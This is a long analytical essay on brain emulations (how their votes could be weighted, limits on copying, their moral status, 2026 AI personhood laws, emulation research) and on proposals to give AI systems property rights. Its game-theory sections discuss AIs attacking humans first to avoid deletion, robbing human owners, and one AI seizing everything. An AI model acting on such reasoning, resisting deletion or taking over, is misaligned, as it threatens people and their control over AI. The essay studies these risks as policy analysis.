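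Shulman and Bostrom add that paying according to need would not help humans. Money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year, so a government that wanted to do the most good would pay the digital mind. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the strong claims of a single remarkable mind with the combined claims of a crowd. The objection doesn't affect this example, which depends only on a crowd of minds with ordinary claims.

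A government could pay only biological humans. But this would formally divide them from emulations, which Hanson thought dangerous, and emulations would have good reason to vote against such payments.

### Other ways to count votes

Changing how votes are counted produces very different results. For example, a country might have 10 million humans, who own half of all wealth, and a billion emulations, who run at a thousand times human speed and belong to 1,000 copy families of equal size.

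| Rule | Humans' share of the votes | Average weight of an emulation's vote, if a human's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 1% | 1 |
| One vote for each original person, whole or divided among copies | 99.99% | One millionth |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| Votes in proportion to wealth | 50% | One hundredth |

A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford asked for ideas on this problem in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion. One commenter proposed that anyone who makes a copy should split their voting power with it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same rule. John would then gain no voting power by making 2 million copies. If John and his copies instead shared a single undivided vote, any of them who disagreed with the rest would have no say.

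Dividing a vote among copies favours humans and anyone who rarely copies. It also requires a rule for what happens to a copy's share when the copy ends. If the share returns to the family, leaders can gain voting power by deleting members who disagree with them. If the share disappears, a worker who gives half of its remaining vote to a new task copy every morning has less than a thousandth of a vote after ten days. Families could avoid dividing their votes by passing off copies as newly scanned people, so officials would need reliable records of every emulation's origin.

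Emulations would probably not accept such a tiny vote as fair for long. A copy that has lived apart from its original for thirty years has its own friends, work and opinions, and human parents do not lose half their vote when they have a child. Another commenter on *Ideas wanted* therefore suggested giving copies a full vote after a delay, as countries do with children. But an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human lives through eighteen years in under a week. Families could also train copies to keep voting together, and a government that required copies to differ politically from their originals would in effect be choosing the election result.

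In his book, Hanson concludes that one vote for each emulation "works badly" and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. An emulation that runs ten times faster than a human experiences forty years during a government's four-year term, so it has more at stake. Weighting would also keep John from gaining millions of votes inexpensively by running slow copies, because 2 million copies at a thousandth of human speed would have only 2,000 votes in total. But an emulation's speed depends on how much hardware it can rent, so the rule gives power to the rich and almost none to humans or retired emulations. Emulations could also cheat by speeding up whenever officials measured them, and Hanson admits that enforcement would require intrusive monitoring.

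In *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, a podcast host with the pen name Socrates (2013) attacked a draft of Hanson's book for giving a mind that ran a thousand times faster a thousand times the votes. He called the draft extremist politics disguised as social science. He later objected that votes and citizenship were for sale in the society Hanson described. Hanson can reply that he was forecasting, but a forecast that emulations will weight votes by speed is bad news for humans too.

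Weighting votes by wealth would protect humans best at the start, when they own nearly everything and emulations have the most to gain by robbing them. The protection would fade as humans' share of wealth fell, and owners could evade the rule by hiding their debts. Emulations who rent their hardware and own nothing would have no vote, so they would have little reason to respect the result.

All these rules assume that officials can tell where one person ends and another begins. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman for trying to adapt human rights to a world in which that assumption may fail. Emulations that stayed close to human minds would be easier to count than most digital minds, but the rules would still be hard to apply to a family of copies that constantly split and ended.

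### Licences and endowments

A government could instead limit the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom defend this by imagining a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Without limits on births, any welfare system would soon go bankrupt, so people would surely accept some limits. They argue that if a limit would be acceptable for humans in that case, a similar limit may be acceptable for emulations.

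One option is a fixed number of licences to copy. If licences keep the pay for a job at $20,000 while an emulation costs $5,000 to run, each licence is worth up to $15,000 a year to whoever holds it, whether worker or employer. Everyone with a computer also has a reason to make copies secretly, as in Hanson's example of John Smith and his 10,000 hidden workers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion expected this to produce either a huge population of copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally suppressed.

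Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies so that nobody gains by making them. People would still have a motive to make copies for their labor, even if they could no longer use them for votes. The limit also punishes the copy for something its maker did. Another forum proposal was to transfer the maker's property and rights to the illegal copy. But an emulation that thinks of its copy as itself would not mind the transfer. And if someone made a hundred copies, each would receive only a hundredth of a vote and perhaps too little money to live on.

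Shulman and Bostrom also suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to first post a bond that covers its needs. At 10 percent interest, a fund of $50,000 would pay $5,000 a year indefinitely. The copy's creditors must have no claim on the fund, because otherwise a lender could put up the money and take it back when the copy lost its job. If a lender expected the copy to work for five years, the copy's wage would then have to rise from $5,000 to at least about $13,200 a year for the lender to recover the money with interest.

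A smaller endowment could guarantee just a retirement at a thousandth of human speed. A fund of $50 would be enough, and for a long-lived worker it would add about $13 a year to the wage over the same five years. But the rule would nearly eliminate hour-long task copies, because a machine running 24 of them a day would need $438,000 a year in new endowments, nearly ninety times its running cost. So employers would argue that a task copy is only a temporary part of an existing worker, or move their hardware to a country without the rule.

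Endowments seem the fairest of these limits, because they benefit the new copy as well as everyone else. They would also stop copies from draining the basic income if the law subtracted the endowment's earnings from the payment. Poor emulations might still resent a rule that let only the rich have copies. John could also endow 2 million slow copies for $100 million, so a country would need to divide votes as well to protect its elections.

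Any limit on copying would face the enforcement problem Hanson raised against Hughes. Hanson doubts that governments could easily manage the surveillance this would require. Bostrom and Shulman think governments will need such surveillance anyway, because someone could imprison or torture minds inside a computer without anyone outside knowing.

### What humans may do to keep emulations peaceful

These rules matter morally only if emulations have claims of their own. In their 2015 paper *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. They also argue that some possible artificial minds would not differ from humans in any relevant way. Those minds would therefore deserve the same consideration as humans. The argument applies most easily to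 emulations because they would share a human's memories, hopes and fears. Someone who thinks a computer cannot be conscious would reject the comparison.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also reject the idea that a created mind owes its maker so much that the maker may end it at will. They imagine a couple who give a child eight happy years and then painlessly kill him because they would rather buy a boat. The child would not have existed if his parents had expected to support him to adulthood, but that does not excuse them. Socrates made a similar complaint about Hanson's evictions, comparing them to shooting people who fail to pay their rent. Hanson has a better answer than the parents, at least for short-lived copies, because the emulation agreed to the terms.

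In his 2014 paper *Ethics of Brain Emulations*, Anders Sandberg proposed that, until anyone knows which emulations can feel, people should assume an emulation may have any mental property the original had and treat it accordingly. Researchers would give an emulated mouse the same protection from pain as a living one, which might be easier because they could block its pain signals without a drug's side effects. The first human emulations might wake up confused or damaged, and a volunteer could hardly give informed consent to a condition nobody had experienced.

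Bradley and Saad use a fictional case to develop their argument that making minds safe can wrong them. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers trick Emma into believing she has escaped and give her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and try again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. The company allows limited use of Emma after about 10 million experienced years of this work, which take just under two calendar years. It then tests groups of copies for another 10 billion experienced years before general release.

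Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities, and denies her a vote, property and contracts. The company cannot easily plead self-defence, since it created the danger. Giving Emma extra pleasure would not make up for these wrongs. A person who punches a colleague still wrongs her even if he once helped her get a raise. Happiness given to a later Emma also does nothing for an earlier version that the company deleted.

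Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating such minds until they have answers, though they do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible. Their argument is strongest against building a mind like Emma by trial and error. A faithful copy of one volunteer would begin with an ordinary human character, so engineers would have much less to correct. But a law that gave each copy a millionth of a vote would still nearly deny it a vote.

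Shulman and Bostrom are more willing to design minds that support human rights and property. They argue that programmers who build a mind from scratch must give it some preferences, so they may as well choose good ones, and that such a mind might have no deeper desires for those preferences to suppress. Neither defence works well for an emulation, because its makers could leave the scanned person's preferences alone, and any loyalty they add may conflict with the rest of that person's character. Choosing volunteers who already care about humans therefore seems much easier to defend than altering people who do not.

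Humans might need only a small share of a much larger economy. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 percent and humans the rest. If the economy grew a millionfold, the humans' 0.01 percent would be worth a hundred times today's entire economy. Emulations could accept this split while giving up almost nothing. But each later generation would have to honor it, so humans would still depend on the voting rules.

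### Personhood laws in 2026

By late June 2026, before any human emulation existed, legislators in at least nine American states had introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Legal personhood lets its holder own property, make contracts and sue. It is not limited to humans, since companies have it too.

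Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed Senate Bill 837 in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that the bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being," "life" and "natural person." AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reported that Governor Bill Lee then signed it, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

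Other bills have made less progress. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a similar measure. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would," according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported that the bill cleared a Senate committee, but it apparently did not become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reported that the White House intervened against a Missouri bill that combined a ban on AI personhood with a ban on harmful deepfakes.

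A pending Ohio bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient," according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. The bill would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*.

Legislators were thinking of chatbots, and a court would have to decide whether "artificial intelligence" includes a scanned human mind. If the term does, an emulation in these states could not own its savings or sign a loan, and whoever owned the hardware would in practice own the worker. Hanson replied to Caplan that laws against killing would protect the first emulations. Such a ruling would weaken that argument, because deleting an emulation would probably not be homicide if the law says it is neither a human being nor alive.

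The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical, since researchers are still learning about AI cognition. A legislature could avoid part of the problem by exempting emulations of particular people or by giving the law an expiry date. It could also repeal the law later, but emulations would have no vote on the repeal.

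## How far brain emulation has come, 2008 to 2026

No court has had to rule on whether such a law covers an emulated person, because nobody is close to making one. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that human emulations might be possible before mid-century, and emulations of simple mammals ten or twenty years earlier. The date depended on how much detail a model would need. They listed eleven levels of detail, from a model that treats the brain as a few working modules down to one that tracks quantum effects. Most participants in their workshop thought one of three middle levels would be enough.

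| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second for a human brain | Forecast year for a $1 million computer that fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and how strongly each synapse passes the signal on | $10^{18}$ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the currents in different parts of each cell | $10^{22}$ | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | $10^{25}$ | 2044 |

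The 2019 forecast was far too optimistic about price. Frontier, in Tennessee, became the first computer to pass $10^{18}$ calculations per second on the standard speed test in 2022, and it cost around $600 million. The guess about simple mammals also looks doubtful, since nobody yet has a complete wiring map of a mouse's brain, though slow computers are not the main reason.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

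Emulating a brain requires recording what its neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building a model from both. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on all three in five animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to the synapse | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All of it, in about ten worms | About half | Basic movement |
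| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80 percent of the brain | Turning to follow a moving scene |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All of it | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent | About a million | Patches of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or about a millionth | Tiny samples in hospital patients | Human-sized networks of very simple neurons |

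Instruments can now record about a hundred times as much information per second from neurons as they could in 2008. But the widest recordings last minutes or hours and usually require researchers to hold the animal's head still. They also typically capture one to thirty images a second, too slow to show each time a neuron fires.

Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish maps cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse map would cost $7 billion and a human map $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues set budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.20 per neuron. They project a cost of roughly $1 per neuron by 2030, but they extrapolate from three small animals, and mammals' neurons are longer and more tangled. People have fully checked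 only 104 of the about 16,000 cells in the human sample.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly every neuron, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron as at least a single point that adds up its inputs, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. The standard does not require learning, so a model could meet it and still be unable to form a lasting memory. An emulated contract lawyer in that condition might know a great deal of law but would soon forget who her client was. She would also forget any promise she made after waking, so she could not keep it.

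### Why data is scarcer than hardware

Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans since 1986, and a laptop could run a model of that size. Yet nobody has made a model whose behavior generally matches a living worm's, so something other than computing power must be missing.

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but much of what it leaves out concerns how those connections work. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists the missing information, including the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before it passes a signal on, and each neuron's electrical properties.

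Recordings can supply some of this, but they are often not enough. Suppose a neuron receives signals from cells A and B, which always fire together during an experiment, and each joint signal raises the neuron's voltage by 8 units. The two synapses might contribute 4 units each, or 7 and 1. Models with either pair of numbers would predict every recording perfectly, but their predictions would differ if A fired alone. To find out which is right, the experimenter has to silence one of the cells and see what changes. Doing this for millions of synapses takes a huge number of experiments.

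The recordings should also come from the same animal as the map, and such paired data are exceptionally rare. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers have to finish all their recordings first. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording individual neurons across a whole mammal brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from flies and fish how a neuron's shape and chemistry predict its behaviour, then applying those rules to mapped mammal brains. Nobody has yet shown that this would work well enough to preserve a person's memories and character.

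A rich company could probably run a human emulation today, perhaps slowly, if it had the data to build one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running one in real time would take about $10^{19}$ calculations per second and 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory. A recent AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so it would take roughly 3,500 to 10,400 chips just to store the model. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $10,000 to $31,000 an hour. AI companies already run clusters with more chips than that.

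### What the 2026 fly models show

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and then ate. The company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. It made more modest claims in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

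The brain model has about 50 million synaptic connections and 139,255 neurons, a count that comes from Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Each neuron follows a simple rule called leaky integrate-and-fire:

$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = -v + u(t).$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, $u$ is the push from incoming signals, and $\tau$ measures how slowly the charge leaks away. When $v$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and $v$ returns to zero. If the threshold is 7 and $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, the neuron fires about every 24 milliseconds under a steady push of 10 and never fires under a steady push of 6. Mineault explains that the earlier model on which Eon built gives every neuron the same threshold and timing. The model sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses on the map and multiplying by a single constant, which researchers found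 by trial and error.

In Eon's model fly, the brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the activity spreads through the network. If it reaches the neurons that start grooming in real flies, a separate program, which learned its movements by imitating real flies, moves the legs. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon's engineers used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each affects movement. The model fly has working eyes, but what they detect has little influence on its behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

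The model does show that a wiring map and very crude neurons are enough to link the taste of sugar to feeding, and a touch on the antennae to grooming. The lifelike walk is much weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained a separate network to turn the worm's output into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues point out that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning took place in the part they trained, so realistic walking doesn't show that the brain model behind it is accurate. Their experiment weakens Eon's grooming result less, because the grooming signal passes through neurons that biologists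 have linked to grooming in real flies.

Eon's fly comes close to the minimum standard for an emulation and falls short mainly because it barely distinguishes one type of cell from another. Still, it could not learn where it had found food yesterday. (Philip Shiu, who worked on the fly, is a co-author of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and owns part of Eon, an interest that the report's website declares.)

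On 3 September 2026, researchers at Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map so far. It has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now trace a command from the brain towards the muscles instead of guessing where it goes.

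Programmers soon connected the map to video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensing to moving. In one, a fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but the demonstration's creator said the model was overtrained on one track and could not play others. The map is a better basis for a model than the one Eon had in March, but it still lacks the strengths and timings a model needs.

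### A model trained on recordings

Stanford University announced a very different project in November 2026. Its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). They call the planned model a digital twin of the human brain. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the first experiments, in which volunteers watch, listen to, remember and describe scenes. One scanner locates brain activity to the nearest millimetre, and another tracks it millisecond by millisecond.

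Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it predicts the recordings, but those numbers need not correspond to neurons or synapses. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 neurons, so each reading from the first scanner blends the activity of thousands of them, and many different patterns of firing would produce the same reading. The twin would therefore be a simulation, not an emulation. It might predict how people's brains respond to a face or a sentence, but it would not contain a particular volunteer's memories and skills, so nobody could use it to copy her and hire out the copies.

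The Stanford team hopes that matching both kinds of recording at once will reveal much finer detail, perhaps as fine as electrodes inside the brain could. That could help doctors, but it would not reveal the wiring of one person's brain. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

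### AI arrived first

Hanson's 1994 forecast assumed that emulations would come before human-level AI. AI now writes software, proves theorems and does much other skilled work, while nobody has emulated the brain of any mammal. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its AI agents completed 46 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

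These systems still fail at many tasks, and people set the direction of the research. But so much work on emulation remains that it could regain the lead only if AI stopped improving for a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues think that with much more money, models of insects and small fish could arrive within a decade. They describe emulating a human brain as a project for an international coalition with at least $10 billion, in about a decade or later.

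Running costs would also have to fall a long way. At $20,000 an hour, running a human emulation all year would cost $175 million. To reach the $5,000 a year used in earlier examples, the price would have to halve about 15 times, which would take 30 years at one halving every two years. Better software could shorten that time. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so a program that updated only the active ones would avoid most of the calculation, though it would still have to store every synapse.

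High speeds would be harder still. If a model updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond, a computer running it a thousand times faster than a brain must finish each update in a tenth of a microsecond, including any messages between chips. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, less than the length of many data centres. The fast workers in Hanson's book would therefore need compact machines designed for them.

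### Whether emulation research is worth paying for

Some people concerned with AI safety now advise against funding emulation because it will probably arrive too late to affect the transition to advanced AI. Even a superintelligent AI could not avoid the slow physical steps. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature, and a careful team would test its whole method on mice before destroying a human brain. They argue that emulation would therefore probably take at least a year after such an AI arrived, and by then AI would be doing the same mental work much more cheaply. An emulation might also be unreliable, since small changes in brain chemistry can alter a living person's memory and mood. If its learning rules were slightly wrong, it might behave like someone on a powerful drug.

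The best reply is that some people might pay a very high price for a mind with ordinary human motives. If governments agreed to halt the development of more advanced AI, they might spend billions on a few emulated scientists whom they had reason to trust. But the halt would have to last until emulation was developed, and living scientists using existing AI tools could do much of the same work for less. This possibility is some reason to fund a small programme, but not to expect millions of emulated workers.

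A more serious charge is that the research is harmful. An emulation depends on many separate discoveries, and researchers will make some of them years before the rest. If a team works out how the human cortex learns before it can scan a whole brain, AI developers could use the discovery at once to build more powerful systems. If the team uses machine learning to fill the gaps in its model, it may make the model more capable without making it more human. On this view, emulation research increases the danger from AI unless it succeeds completely, and most projects will stop before they do.

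Supporters can answer that neuroscience has contributed few of the ideas behind current AI. A rough calculation suggests that one project might have little effect. Zanichelli and colleagues put the world's funding for basic neuroscience at about $500 million a year, so a $100 million project would add a fifth to one year's spending. If neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, which is only a guess, the project would speed up that year's progress by 0.6 percent, or about two days. Wiring maps also seem less risky than studies of learning, because they show which cells connect but not how the connections change.

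But the calculation assumes that discoveries arrive steadily, and one discovery about learning could matter far more than the average discovery. Neuroscience may have contributed little to AI because it has so far found little that AI developers could use. So the danger is probably small for projects like the fly maps and larger for research into how brains learn, which is what the fly models most need.

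### What remains of the emulation labour market

In Hanson's economy, investors copy a worker as long as the copy can earn more than its hardware costs. Clients will not pay an emulation more than the price of having AI do the same work, unless they particularly want a human mind. Without such clients, investors make copies only if running an emulation costs less than that price. If AI drafts a year's worth of contracts for $200, an emulated lawyer who costs $5,000 a year to run would lose $4,800 a year, and no lender would pay to copy her. Cheaper hardware would not necessarily help, because it would lower the price of AI too.

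Emulations could compete with AI if they needed less computing for some kinds of work, or if customers insisted on a human mind. Otherwise there would probably be few of them, living on savings or support from sponsors. They might be people who wanted to survive the death of their bodies, or research volunteers.

This would make conflict between emulations and biological humans less likely. If AI does nearly all the work, almost every emulation would start out like Hanson's retirees, with the same interest in property rights as humans. But these emulations could do little to protect humans, because AI systems would make up most of the workforce and perhaps the police and armies too.

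Parts of Hanson's economics still apply if AI arrives before brain emulation. Wages can fall to the cost of hardware, and income can move to the owners of capital, whenever anyone can copy a worker cheaply, whether or not that worker began as a brain. His 1998 growth model was about intelligent machines in general. The arguments that relied on human character are harder to apply to AI. AI systems learn a great deal from human writing and may pick up human motives, but their developers cannot get those motives just by choosing the right person to scan.

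## The property-rights argument applied to AI systems, 2024 to 2026

Developers cannot count on an AI system to feel sympathy or gratitude towards humans, so recent writers have looked for reasons that even a selfish AI would have to keep the peace. Two proposals adapt Hanson's case for shared law to this purpose. Both would let AI systems own property, but they differ on whether peace requires humans to still have something to sell.

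### From one decisive fight to repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. They have in mind systems roughly as capable as humans, whose goals differ from what their makers intended. Humans could switch off much weaker systems, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear or gain from humans.

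Under current law, a company owns its AI outright. If the AI's goals overlap 40 percent with the company's, and a newer model's would overlap 80 percent, the company gains by deleting the old model, and courts and police would enforce its right to do so. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to attack first, and to attack humans in general, because the government would side with the company. Humans who foresaw that attack would have reason to act even earlier.

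Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between AIs and humans. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or leave it alone. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Both attack | Only one side attacks | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs have no rights | 1,000 each | Attacker 5,000, victim 0 | 3,000 each |
| AIs can own property and make contracts | 1,000 each | Attacker 5,000, victim 0 | 3 each in every round of trade |

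Without rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty would not solve it, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to punish it.

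A law that only forbade humans to delete AIs or rewrite their goals would be fragile. Humans would then make the AIs work for them. The AIs would accept this only if their payoff exceeded the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would insist on more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. A total of 5,000 could be split into 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans, but no split of 4,000 or less would satisfy both sides. Humans would also lose from every improvement in the AIs' treatment, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that the law would last.

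Humans and AIs can both benefit from trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. If nobody enforces the bargain, a side that takes the goods without giving anything in return gets a payoff of 5, while each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain. A court that makes cheats pay damages cuts the 5 to 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and its right to sue stops people from destroying the AI to avoid paying. Each bargain is small enough for a court to enforce, and the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001, which is more than an attacker gets.

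### How much trade it would take

Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic overstates the incentive for peace because it fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when the attack comes, as if the attacker lost everything it had already earned by trading. A real attacker would probably keep those earnings, so only future trade could deter it.

Let $v$ be what each side gains from a round of trade, $A$ the payoff from a surprise attack, and $d$ the chance in each round that trade ends for some unrelated reason. Future trade is then worth $v/d$ on average, and keeping the peace pays only if

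$$d < \frac{v}{A}.$$

With a gain of 3 and an attack worth 5,000, the discount per round, $d$, must be below 0.06 percent. That allows about a 20 percent chance each year that trade will end if the two sides trade daily, but only about 3 percent if they trade weekly. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and write that it would generally just mean more rounds, but no number of rounds is enough if $d$ is above the limit.

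A known end date is even worse for peace. If both sides know that human work will be worthless after 3,000 rounds, then with 1,666 rounds left the remaining trade is worth 4,998, and each side would rather attack. Each side can foresee this and would rather attack one round sooner, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end.

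Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable for a very long time because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire humans to look after its servers and save the chips for work it values more. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which humans also need, would do better to let humans starve.

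Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. If AI drafts a year's worth of contracts for $200, as in the earlier example, a human lawyer can charge at most $200 for the same work, and an AI that killed her would lose very little.

Even when trade is valuable, both sides may still attack out of mistrust. Let $V$ be what lasting peace is worth to each side, and $q$ the chance that the other side will keep it. Keeping the peace pays if

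$$q > \frac{1000}{V-4000}.$$

Each side must be 91 percent sure that the other will cooperate if peace is worth 5,100, but only 17 percent sure if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein want legislators to grant AIs rights before any AI is dangerous, partly because humans would be giving something up, which would be a convincing sign that they intend to cooperate.

They also describe a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would expect to end up with 40 percent of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. The result is much less comforting if each side's share of resources does not match its strength. If AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning, they would expect 76 percent from a war. They would then prefer peace only if humans owned less than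 24 percent or trade made up the difference, but humans would start out owning nearly everything.

### Why idle owners might still be safe

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His essay *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, refers readers to Hanson's 2009 post and shares its central idea, that secure property is a focal point and that robbing humans would make every AI fear being next. Robbing humans would also give everyone less reason to work and invest, leaving even the thieves with less to buy. The argument does not assume that humans have any work to sell, because both harms would arise even if humans lived entirely on income from their property.

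In a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan suggested to Assadi that AIs could distinguish between owners who do something useful and owners who do nothing. Working AIs could then rob the idle without fearing for their own property. Assadi replied by imagining three grades of AI. The weakest grade still works today, but better models will make it obsolete, and it will then live on its savings, just as humans do. He argued that this grade would therefore be foolish to help establish a rule that allows robbing owners who do nothing useful.

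Hanson had made a similar point about emulations who expect to retire. It applies less well to AIs, because a developer has little reason to build a worker that wants to retire, and an owner might keep upgrading an AI instead of replacing it. Assadi answered that humans might be upgraded too. He added that even if the best AIs never became obsolete, robbing humans might alarm weaker AIs and lead them to strike or demand higher pay.

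Filan then pointed out that AIs have a motive for conquest that humans lack, because an AI can run more copies of itself on computers it seizes from rivals. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the victims could leave nothing worth taking. This might protect AIs that control their own hardware, but it would not help a human whose wealth is in shares, because thieves would only have to change the record of who owns them.

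A rough calculation shows how much the loss of trust would have to cost. Suppose humans own a share $h$ of all wealth, and robbing them slows the growth of the thieves' wealth by $g$ a year. The thieves' gain disappears after

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1}{1-h}$$

years. If humans own 5 percent and growth falls by one percentage point, the thieves are worse off after about five years. If humans own half, it takes 69 years. Like the fear of being next, this deterrent is weakest while humans are rich.

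Assadi would give rights only to AIs with lasting goals, which he thinks today's models lack. Such AIs could refuse work and keep their wages, so Filan asked why anyone would pay to build them. Assadi expects developers to train AIs that choose to pay back their costs, which would give companies a commercial reason to work out how to align AIs with human wishes. Filan objected that a developer able to do this could presumably make its AIs safe without property rights. Assadi agreed that rights would matter much less then, but he expects values to drift over many generations of models. He would also accept a law giving the developer a fixed share of an AI's earnings, which resembles the loans that pay for copies in Hanson's economy.

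### Three rules that could replace the existing one

AIs might replace the existing property rules if they expected to gain more than they lost by doing so. Assadi considers three alternatives, the simplest being that one AI outgrows everyone else and takes everything. He agrees that property rights would not restrain an AI that needed nobody's trust, but he thinks such an AI is unlikely to exist. Whether one could emerge depends on $r$, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Without new hardware, progress can keep accelerating if $r$ is above one but slows if it is below one. Shulman's 2008 model of a hard takeoff depended on the same unknown.

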